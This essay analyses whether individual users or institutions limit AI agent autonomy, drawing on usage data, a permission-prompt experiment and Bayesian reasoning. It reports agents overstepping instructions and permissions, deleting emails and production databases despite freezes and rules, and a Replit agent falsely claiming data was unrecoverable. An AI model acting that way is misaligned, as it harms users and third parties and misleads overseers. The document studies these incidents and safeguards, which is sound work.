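# Individual recklessness and institutional gatekeeping in the delegation of tasks to AI agents

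## The dispute over who decides how much autonomy AI agents get

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a payment account. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent edits the file, sends the message or places the order itself. Its autonomy is how far it may act without a person approving or directing each step. People disagree about whether that limit is set in practice by the individuals who switch agents on or by the employers, regulators, courts and insurers whose consent many uses require.

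Take a software developer who runs a coding agent on a personal computer. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, by default requires the user to approve each action, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Such a request for approval is a permission prompt. Prompts are tedious, so the developer turns on bypass mode, a setting that lets a coding agent act with no prompts at all. Only the developer had to agree. (The company that sells the agent gave its consent earlier, when it built the setting.)

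Now suppose that a hospital wants an agent to change patients' prescriptions. More people have a say:

- The hospital's management. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 essay by a group that forecasts very fast AI progress, describes how a hospital buys a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The medical director sits through long meetings, makes an official decision and pays the vendor; IT experts connect the tool to the hospital's systems; the doctors go to training sessions.
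- The regulator. In the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) supervises medical devices, and software that alters treatment may count as one.
- The doctors who answer for the prescriptions, under their professional codes and at the risk of a malpractice suit.
- The insurer that pays malpractice claims and the court that rules on them. The court comes in only after a patient has suffered harm, but the hospital has to reckon with it beforehand.

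A gatekeeper is a body whose refusal can stop or restrict a deployment, or make it more costly. Permitted autonomy is the most autonomy that a deployment's gatekeepers allow. A deployment is consequential if an error can seriously harm people other than the one who switched the agent on, as with the prescription agent. Software work can be consequential too. If the same developer connects the same agent to an employer's live customer database, the case becomes closer to that of the prescription agent.

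### Autonomy, capability and reliability

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so an agent does not automatically get more autonomy as it gets better. They sort agents by the role that the design leaves to the user. Their running example varies only that role, keeping the same model, tools, computer and request, which is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

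| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on demand: suggests search queries, summarises a report, completes code | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share of the tasks in parallel | Edits the plan, keeps some tasks, takes over others at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and works for long stretches, asking for preferences and expertise | Gives feedback and pauses the work, but may have no means of taking it over |
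| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or an action that needs sign-off | Supplies logins, approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything and works around obstacles | Reads the activity log and can press an emergency off-switch |

A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one can run alone on a simple, well-defined job. The developer can raise an agent's autonomy from low to high by turning on bypass mode, a single setting that leaves the model unchanged.

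Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent's tools help determine its agency. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. A hospital can therefore limit its prescription agent's autonomy by requiring a doctor to approve each change, or limit its agency by letting it read the records but not change them.

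Feng and colleagues recommend the operator role for high-stakes tasks that need expertise. They consider the approver role suitable for work with many small decisions, though they worry that bored users will approve any request. They would mostly confine fully autonomous agents to closed environments, where mistakes cannot affect the outside world.

All this advice is for agent developers, but Feng and colleagues also propose giving an outside body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit, a say in the decision. This body would test an agent and issue an autonomy certificate stating the highest level of autonomy the agent is permitted with given tools in a given environment. A new tool or environment would require a new certificate. The proposal does not explain what would stop a user from ignoring the certificate.

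A sensible limit on an agent's autonomy depends on its reliability, which is how consistently it does a task correctly under real conditions, as distinct from whether it can do the task at all. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four parts. Consistency is repeatable behaviour, robustness is steadiness when conditions vary, predictability is knowing when failure is likely, and safety is a bound on the damage a failure can do.

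Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistent an agent's outcomes are separately from how capable it is. They run the same task many times, take the share *p* of runs that succeed, and compute (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0 because its next result is unpredictable, and one that succeeds in nine runs out of ten scores 0.64. An agent that fails every time scores a perfect 1 because its outcome never varies. They calculate safety as one minus the product of a violation's probability and its expected severity. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity in one task out of a hundred would still score 0.99, though that rate would be dangerous if the tasks were prescriptions. They therefore keep safety out of their overall average and treat it as a hard constraint.

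In tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, accuracy rose clearly over 24 months of model releases, while reliability barely changed. The tests covered ordinary variation and faults but not deliberate attacks, so they don't show how the same agents behave when someone is trying to mislead them.

Over-delegation can now be defined exactly as giving a system more autonomy than its reliability justifies, given the harm an error would do. The potential harm matters because a 90% success rate may be fine for sorting holiday photographs but indefensible on a hospital ward.

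### The argument from reckless users

Some people who follow AI expect agents' autonomy to stay below their capability because people will not delegate as much as agents could handle. Some evidence supports this hypothesis, called the willingness limit. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people strongly preferred to keep control and have the machine assist, and in which trust was the factor most closely correlated with willingness to delegate. Students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) trusted a general-purpose agent for some tasks but stopped trusting it when an action was irreversible and visible to outsiders. Some later regretted delegating even though the output was correct, because the agent had done more than they meant to authorise.

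The closest thing to usage data comes from Anthropic, which describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50 percent chance of success. In Claude Code use, even the 99.9th percentile of uninterrupted working time was about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures how hard a task is for a human and the second how long the agent runs. Most people would also want a success rate far above 50 percent before leaving an agent unsupervised, so part of the overhang may reflect sound judgement about reliability. The companies that make this argument also sell agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software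 development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also say models can already do more than people ask of them.

Against the willingness limit stands a short argument:

1. If reluctance to delegate limited autonomy, people would not give a system more autonomy than its reliability justifies.
2. Some people plainly do.
3. So reluctance will not limit autonomy.

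Few would contest premise 2, because many users have let agents act freely on critical data. Premise 1 is weaker than it looks, because the conclusion follows only if it applies to everyone, and hardly anyone who believes in a willingness limit claims that. They mean a general tendency, which can hold despite many exceptions.

A more interesting reply is to accept premise 1 but question whom premise 2 covers. The reckless users are individuals who didn't need anyone else's agreement. Consequential deployments need institutional approval, and a hospital does not become willing to automate prescriptions because a programmer elsewhere has turned off the prompts. On this view, the conclusion may hold for personal computers but not for hospitals, banks and courts.

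The reply holds only if consequential uses cannot easily bypass the gatekeepers and the gatekeepers are more careful than the boldest users.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on consequential tasks

The strongest published case for the institutional reply is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they analyse highly consequential tasks separately from the rest. Adoption is slow everywhere because people and organisations take time to change their habits. Where an error could do serious harm, safety concerns slow it further, so adoption figures for everyday chatbots are a poor guide to adoption in intensive care.

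Their main evidence is a list of about 50 applications that use machine learning to predict how individuals will behave or fare and then make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal risk, insurance and child maltreatment. Most of these use statistical techniques that are decades old, chiefly regression on a few hand-picked variables. Transformers, the type of model behind current chatbots, do not appear on the list.

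Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this lag to the difficulty of testing. The more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee every condition it will encounter. A sepsis predictor from the medical software company Epic looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and gave physicians too many false alerts. One of its inputs turned out to be whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the model had been using the treatment to predict the condition.

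Safety concerns also slow learning on the job. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and other games, could play against itself without risk and needed only hours. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades, because developers could not safely put large numbers of immature cars on real roads. Regulators such as the FDA, and laws such as the EU AI Act with its strict requirements for high-risk systems, make such caution mandatory. The essay also expects the market to discourage poorly controlled AI, which it says will be "too error prone to make business sense".

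It is unclear how far this evidence applies to agents. The list of 50 applications covers prediction tools, most of them built long before anyone could buy an agent, and Narayanan and Kapoor claim only that their evidence is consistent with strong safety limits. The sepsis case also complicates their argument. It shows why hospitals should be slow to adopt such tools, but the gatekeepers had already allowed this one to be used on patients when it performed so badly.

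Slow adoption also does not necessarily mean low autonomy. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect people to keep approving every action an agent takes. They think that in most settings such review either becomes rubber-stamping or loses out to a less safe competitor. They favor audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic stops instead. An institution could follow all of that advice and still allow agents considerable autonomy, but later and with conditions.

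The essay leaves out military AI and addresses deliberate misuse with a separate argument. Kapoor and Narayanan stated explicitly in May 2026 that misuse is treated separately because an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt anything.

### The objection that users go round the institution

The AI Futures Project replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked only at the most conservative actors, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. The old sepsis tools needed a hospital's consent because someone had to buy them, install them and train the staff, while a general-purpose chatbot requires none of this. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. It says that much of this use bypasses institutions and that people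 often adopt AI against company policy. The adopters that matter most in its own forecast are AI companies, governments and the military. It says the AI companies face little regulation and already use their own latest models.

If that is right, the institutional reply loses the first thing it needs. A gatekeeper cannot refuse what nobody asks it to approve.

In a guide for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that most tasks are mundane even in high-risk professions, and that a count of doctors who use AI includes those who have it transcribe dictated notes. In a survey by the American Medical Association, about 12 percent of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that use well-founded, since even an unreliable system can help catch errors, and they do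 not think it will lead to doctors handing their decisions to ChatGPT. Malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation all stand in the way.

The 76 percent and 12 percent figures can hardly describe the same behaviour, and much of the dispute is about what counts as clinical use. Other critics care less about that question. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response to the original essay, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor "might be completely right about diffusion" but objects that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and reveals little about the technology. However, one needs facts about institutions to determine who sets an agent's autonomy.

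A doctor who consults a chatbot on a phone still writes the prescription, but an agent that changes prescriptions needs access to the hospital's records. The hospital controls that access, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's position. But doctors, clerks and programmers already have passwords to such systems, and any of them could lend one to an agent without telling anybody. This is the route the AI Futures Project has in mind. The figures both sides cite about doctors cover chatbots and dictation software, with no separate count of agents using a borrowed login.

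## What individual users do with AI agents

Users seldom have to do anything deliberate to give an agent their logins. A coding agent runs with the file permissions of the person who starts it, as the Japanese trade publication @IT explains, and inherits that person's cloud credentials and connections to live databases. Few people list everything their computer can access before starting an agent.

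Four accidents between July 2025 and September 2026 became well known. Their implications for hospitals and banks depend on who granted the access and in what role, whose property was at risk, and who else could have refused.

### Accidents with the user's own data

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, let an open-source agent called OpenClaw tidy her email. It had gained her trust by working well for weeks on a small test mailbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then connected it to her real mailbox and told it to confirm with her before acting. It deleted more than 200 emails without asking her, Dataconomy reports. Commands from her phone did not stop it, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and stopped it there.

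The size of the real mailbox caused the failure. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session exceeds that limit, the agent's software condenses the earlier part, a step called compaction. Compaction dropped Yue's instruction about using the mailbox, but the agent still had access to it. Her test could hardly have revealed the problem, because the small mailbox never reached the limit.

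Yue called it a "rookie mistake", and her job made the story famous. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that her post had close to 10 million views. He also quotes a speaker at a Barcelona trade fair who said that Meta's head of AI safety had lost her entire inbox. But Yue was acting as a private person, with her own computer and email account, and needed nobody's agreement. Ahmed remarks that the mailbox may have mattered only to her. OpenClaw's developers could have protected her by building the confirmation into the program, where compaction would not have affected it.

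The other accident of this kind happened in September 2026, when a software developer lost 48,218 files to Claude Code in under two minutes. The details in TechRadar's *'I broke something'* come only from the developer's own account, in a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

The files belonged to a set of programs for analysing historical data on stock options. The developer wanted 11 repairs and told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten went smoothly. For the last one, the agent had to clear out an old test folder that contained 614 junctions. A junction in Windows looks like an ordinary folder but points to another location on the computer, and these pointed to the working files. The clean-up followed them and deleted about 55,550 files, though the developer had wanted to delete only about 7,300. It also destroyed the stored contents of the Git repository,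 the archive of earlier versions from which the developer might have restored everything. Commenters on Reddit put most of the blame on the developer for keeping no copy on a remote server.

In both cases, the person who switched on the agent also bore the loss, so neither was a consequential deployment, and a gatekeeper would have had little reason to take an interest.

### Founders who answer to nobody

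Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who sell software by subscription. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app for it on Replit, an online platform where the user describes a program in ordinary language and an agent writes it. The agent then deleted the production database, which held the real records. According to SaaStr, the lost records covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

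Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. It also used the same database for testing and live data, so the agent could reach the real records while working on the program. Afterwards the agent wrote that nobody could restore the data. This was false. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covers database changes. Lemkin recovered the records himself, according to Fortune (2025).

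Lemkin granted the access by choosing the platform and letting the agent run, but he did not know that the test database and the live one were the same. SaaStr's account includes the question "Our fault?" but does not answer it. The database belonged to SaaStr, though its entries described people outside the company. Replit could have refused, and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, conceded as much when he said the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". Replit began to separate test databases from live ones automatically and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. Lemkin told Fortune that even with what he had since learned, "the same things would have happened", except that he would have challenged the agent's claim about the lost data.

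At PocketOS, in April 2026, the harm reached people who had never heard of the agent. PocketOS makes software with which car rental firms run their bookings, payments and fleets. Its founder, Jer Crane, published his own account the day after the accident. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

1. Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for tests.
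2. It met a credential that did not match, and set about fixing the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data.
3. It searched for a token, a string that works as a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. The token also permitted deletions. One request removed the production database in nine seconds, together with the backups that Railway kept on the same volume.

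The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at the rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of them. Crane restored a backup that was three months old and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway's account differs on several points. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the token had far more power than its purpose required. Crane had written that Railway's tokens could not be restricted to one environment. Abdelwahab says they could, but admits that the option was not obvious when creating a token. He adds that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, as Crane confirmed in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The lasting damage was therefore much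 smaller than Crane's account suggests, although the disruption that Saturday was serious.

Accounts also differ on what the agent was doing. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* faults PocketOS for using the agent against live infrastructure, while Crane says it was working in staging. Both can be true, because the task concerned staging but a token on the same disk gave the agent access to the live system. Crane does not mention whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands, so it is unclear whether anyone saw a permission prompt.

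Crane allowed this by creating the token, a routine step for a developer. Because he was the founder, it was also his company's decision about how to guard its customers' records. An employer can act as a gatekeeper only if the person who wants to run the agent and the person who can refuse are different people, as they usually are in a hospital. Neither Crane nor Lemkin describes anyone inside his company who could have overruled him.

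The PocketOS case weakens the argument that the need for institutional approval keeps consequential deployments safe from reckless individuals. PocketOS was a consequential deployment, and the only approval available was the founder's own, which it had. The rental firms could in principle have demanded to know how their supplier used agents, but Crane writes that they had no idea any of it was possible.

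The remaining check was the supplier, which can act as a gatekeeper even if it sells to anyone with a credit card. Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but requests sent directly by a program took effect immediately. After the accident, Railway applied the delay to those requests too. Like Replit, it changed the rule for all its customers at once, including founders who would never have set up such a safeguard themselves.

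### Reluctance that nothing enforces

Each of the four users had set limits on the agent, but it turned out to have more autonomy than they wanted. Lemkin declared a freeze, Yue asked for confirmation, the developer on Reddit told the agent to leave the originals alone, and Crane's project had rules against destructive commands.

Their mistake was to put the limit in an instruction to the model, which influences what the model does but does not make anything impossible. As Crane puts it, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." He asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it listed the rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. A model generates such an explanation the same way it generates any other text, so it is poor evidence of the cause. It does show that the rules were available to the model and did not prevent the deletion.

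The willingness limit therefore has a weakness: even reluctant people can over-delegate if they don't restrict the agent's file permissions accordingly. The phrase "reckless users" has a similar weakness. Crane ran an expensive model with written safety rules and believed, with some reason, that he had followed the advice of the companies selling these tools. He had also left a powerful token in a file and had no recent backup outside Railway. One could call that careless, but it is fairly common even in small companies that don't use agents.

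### How often users say yes

The accidents cannot tell us how most people behave, partly because reported cases are a biased sample. Usage data are better for that, and the fullest set is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post of 7 August. In auto mode an automated classifier, instead of the user, allows or blocks each action. Anthropic had offered it as a preview since March, and it published the following figures to justify giving the classifier the job by default:

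- Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts.
- They reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code submits before starting work.
- 25 percent of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.
- 62 percent of users have at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands with which an agent operates the computer.

The first figure does not by itself show that many people approve prompts without reading them, although Anthropic infers this from it and may be right. Approving a safe action is not over-delegation, and Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If 97 percent of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will have a 97 percent approval rate.

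The rejected plans suggest that the same people can be selective. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, and they have no such preference about how an agent lists the files in a folder. The two rates would therefore differ even if users read every prompt carefully.

Bypass mode is stronger evidence, because a user in that mode has given up the chance to refuse an action in advance. But a quarter of sessions may not mean a quarter of users, because people who run many sessions are counted many times. @IT notes that turning the prompts off is inadvisable outside an isolated environment, which implies that it can be sensible inside one. An agent confined to a container with nothing valuable in it can do little damage, even with high autonomy. Anthropic does not report how many of the bypass sessions ran in isolation.

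Users also switch prompts off piecemeal. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. Anthropic gives 5 percent for rules that allow every command and another 43 percent for rules that allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, but it is not clear whether these are shares of all active users or of those who wrote a rule. The second kind of rule allows nearly everything in practice, even though it looks narrow, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere as easily as a shell command can. Crane similarly misjudged the scope of a token that he thought was for web domains.

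### A dangerous command among the prompts

To find out whether people read what they approve, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

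The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent, while the classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. Anthropic also counted how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the other figures in the table come from subtracting these counts.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
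| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, the testers caught few of the commands that the classifier missed. A tester and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. Those six were about 5 percent of the 116 that the classifier let through.

The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the drop, but each tester met only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

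There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic sells both the agent and the classifier, and it published the result to explain a product decision. The testers were not working on their own code, and people who know that an environment is a test may reasonably care less about damaging it. The 89 percent figure is also hard to judge because a classifier that blocked every command would score 100 percent, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands this one blocked in the study.

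I would still not expect better conditions to turn 13.6 percent into anything reassuring.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for confirmation wear people down, but he points out that the classifier missed 11 percent of the commands and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. He would rather run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do harm. That would have prevented the deletions at SaaStr and PocketOS, but it would not have helped Yue, whose agent needed access to the mailbox to do its job.

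Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. The share in auto mode was 2.4 percent. Because these are shares of flagged sessions, they don't measure how often ordinary sessions go wrong. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

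The experiment measures supervision, which determines how much autonomy an agent has in practice. On the scale of Feng and colleagues, a person who answers every prompt is an approver. A person who says yes to every prompt acts more like an observer, and the agent is nearly as free as it would be in bypass mode. Unlike a user in bypass mode, though, this person doesn't know the agent has that freedom.

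Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its own results give little reason to trust a review that follows fifty routine prompts, but they are less informative about someone who sees one prompt a day and knows it matters.

### Experience and interruptions

In the February 2026 study that introduced the "deployment overhang", Anthropic compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had run. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

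Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with about 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops. Anthropic's interpretation is that beginners rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, people who turn off the approval prompts are still supervising, but in a different way.

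The data fit that interpretation, but they also fit others. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was running about five a day. These people probably already differed from casual users when they signed up, so experience may not have changed their behavior. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17 percent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Most of these interruptions were ordinary management of the work and had little to do with danger.

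Interrupting an agent helps less when the agent acts quickly. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and the loss of the 48,218 files took less than two minutes. Yue saw the problem as it happened and tried to intervene, but her commands had no effect. Intervening works when the harm builds up slowly or can be undone, as it usually can in unreleased software. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review it before release, and that the pattern may not carry over to fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

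The two sets of figures can't be joined into a trend because they measure different things. February's 20 to 40 percent covers sessions with full automatic approval among recent customers, sorted by experience, while August's 25 percent refers to the setting in which sessions start. Neither publication separates people who work for themselves from employees whose company controls the settings.

The conclusions are easier to reconcile. In February Anthropic held that users grant models less autonomy than they could handle. Its evidence included its own staff, whose success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. In August it held that users barely check what they approve. Both can be true, because a person can give an agent short, modest tasks and still approve every command with little checking. Such tasks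 keep the agent's autonomy below its capability, but the user is still exposed if one of the commands is bad. Evidence that users assign modest tasks therefore supports the view that their willingness limits the length and ambition of what they delegate, but it doesn't show that anyone restrains the agent when an error would be serious.

Besides Claude Code, the February study examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic had Claude rate each action for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the actions. About 80 percent came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Anthropic found that Claude tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably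 lower than 73 percent.

Few groups of actions combined high risk with high autonomy. Agents that traded cryptocurrency scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while those that retrieved patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. This is roughly what one would expect if someone were limiting agents' autonomy where errors are serious. But Anthropic sees individual actions and little of the organisation around them, so it cannot tell whether any limit came from a cautious user, the product's developer or a clinic's management.

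## What a single case can show about institutions

A reader of the PocketOS story might conclude that hospitals and banks will be just as careless with AI agents. To check that inference, one has to compare how likely such a story is to appear if institutions are careless and if they are careful.

The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, the odds of a hypothesis after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. Someone who starts at even odds and sees evidence with a ratio of 10 ends at 10 to 1, or about 91 percent. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, even if the evidence is shocking.

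### One accident among ten million users

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 million people use AI agents and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious accident in a given year. We would then expect about 100 accidents a year. The probability of a year without any is about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so it is practically certain that someone will have an accident to report.

A report of one person at home recklessly delegating a task to an AI agent should not change anyone's opinion of hospitals. People at home don't ask a hospital for permission, so such a case is just as likely if hospitals are careful as if they are careless (a likelihood ratio of 1).

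This may be too quick, since careful institutions could make private users more careful too. People pick up habits at work, and a safeguard that a software company builds for corporate customers may reach everyone else. The table keeps the figure of 100 accidents for a world of careless institutions and varies the number expected if institutions are careful.

| Accidents expected if institutions are careful | Probability of at least one | Likelihood ratio | Belief that institutions are careless, starting from 50% |
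|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | almost 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 1.00005 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.63 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 10.5 | 91% |

The report is weak evidence about institutions unless careful ones would prevent about 99 percent of private accidents, and it is hard to see how a hospital's purchasing rules could do that. The fact that most accidents never reach a newspaper changes this little. If only one in 20 does, we would still expect five reports a year from 100 accidents, and the probability of at least one is 99.3 percent.

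A full count of accidents would be far more informative. If we expected 10 accidents a year with careful institutions and 100 with careless ones, a count of 90 would leave almost no doubt that institutions were careless. But the press picks the accidents that make good stories, as Summer Yue's did, so four famous cases in fourteen months are compatible with a very wide range of accident rates.

Some single cases are strong evidence, though. Suppose a hospital is reported to have let an agent change prescriptions with no doctor reviewing the changes. Suppose also that there are 5,000 hospitals, and that 1 in 100 would allow this if hospitals are careless, but only 1 in 100,000 if they are careful. The chance of at least one case is then about 5 percent if hospitals are careful, while a case is practically certain if they are careless. A case is therefore about 20 times as likely if hospitals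 are careless, which is enough to raise someone's confidence that they are careless from 50 to 95 percent.

That result depends on a very strict meaning of "careful". If 1 hospital in 1,000 would allow it even in the careful world, we should expect five such hospitals, and the report is again almost no evidence. People who argue from a single institutional failure seldom say how rare they think such failures would be if institutions were doing their job, and without that estimate nobody can tell how strong the evidence is.

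### What a case does prove

A single case proves that the conduct in it is possible. It refutes the claim that nobody would ever act that way, but not a claim about a general tendency, such as the willingness limit.

A single case can also be excellent evidence about conditions that all users of a product share. Every OpenClaw user with a large mailbox ran the same risk as Yue, and every Railway customer ran the same risk as PocketOS. For Replit and Railway, one accident each was enough evidence to change their products, because it revealed a fault that affected all their customers.

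Caution, on the other hand, varies between organisations, so a single case is a sample of one, and not a random one. We can therefore learn a lot from the PocketOS accident about Railway's tokens, a little about founders who guard their own customers' data, and almost nothing about hospitals.

### Why one story persuades

People tend to generalize from a single case even when they are told it is atypical. In an experiment published in 1980 by the psychologists Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett, people learned about one person who abused the welfare system. Some were told that this person was typical of welfare recipients, and others that the person was atypical. The story lowered both groups' opinion of welfare, according to Macmillan's textbook summary, *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*.

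The readers generalised from the case even when they knew it was atypical, which should have stopped them. In the same way, someone could know that Yue's accident was unusual and still think less of how organisations handle agents because of it.

However, the experiment measured attitudes, and someone can feel worse about welfare after reading about a cheat without believing that cheats are any more common. To show that readers had made a statistical mistake, researchers would need to ask them directly how common they think cheats are.

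It is also unclear how much the vividness of the story contributed. Taylor and Thompson reviewed the research on vividness in 1982 and found its effects weak or dependent on conditions. Writing a drier account of the same accident would solve the problem only if vividness were the whole cause. If readers ignore how a case came to their attention, a dull case can mislead them too, and in Hamill's experiment a plain warning that the case was atypical did not help.

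A hospital's board members read the same news as everyone else. They could overreact to a famous accident and ban agents altogether, or hear of one successful deployment and approve a bad plan. Social psychologists have long asked whether a group such as a board is less prone to such mistakes than its members are individually.

### From individual bias to group decisions

A stronger version of the argument from reckless users doesn't rely on newspaper stories. Institutions consist of people, and people approve 97 percent of an agent's permission prompts. If individuals tend to delegate too much, why would a committee of them be different?

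Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, reviewed research comparing bias in individuals and groups. They found fewer than 30 studies, covering 15 kinds of bias, and seven of those kinds had only one study each. Groups were sometimes more biased than individuals, sometimes less, and sometimes equally biased. Greater bias in groups was the most common result, but not by enough to call it the rule.

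Two of their entries are relevant to agents. In one study, sunk costs, meaning money already spent that can't be recovered, influenced groups more than individuals. An employer that has paid for an agent might likewise be tempted to keep using it because of the money spent. The other entry concerns base rates, the general frequencies that people neglect when they judge from a single case. Groups relied more heavily than individuals on the details of the case in front of them, but there was no direct evidence that they neglected base rates more, and one study suggested the opposite. It therefore isn't obvious that a board would resist a persuasive anecdote better than an individual would.

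Kerr and colleagues explain the mixed results with a model that the psychologist J. H. Davis published in 1973. It works as follows:

1. Take the share of individuals who would choose an option on their own.
2. From that share, calculate how likely each possible split is in a group of a given size. In a committee of 11, the split might be 6 to 5, 7 to 4 and so on.
3. For each split, specify the probability that the group will end up choosing the option. This list of probabilities is the decision scheme.
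4. Multiply the two probabilities for each split and add up the results.

The decision scheme summarizes everything that happens between the members' first opinions and the final decision, including persuasion, fatigue and giving in, as well as any formal voting rule.

Suppose that a committee of 11 considers a reckless plan for an agent, and that each member, if asked alone, would approve it with probability 0.3. The members form their opinions independently. The committee's chance of approving the plan then depends almost entirely on the scheme:

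| How the committee settles the matter | Probability of approval |
|---|---|
| It adopts the opinion of one member chosen at random | 0.30 |
| The majority prevails | 0.08 |
| Every option with at least one supporter is equally likely to win | 0.49 |
| One objector is enough to block the plan | 0.000002 |
| One supporter is enough to carry it | 0.98 |

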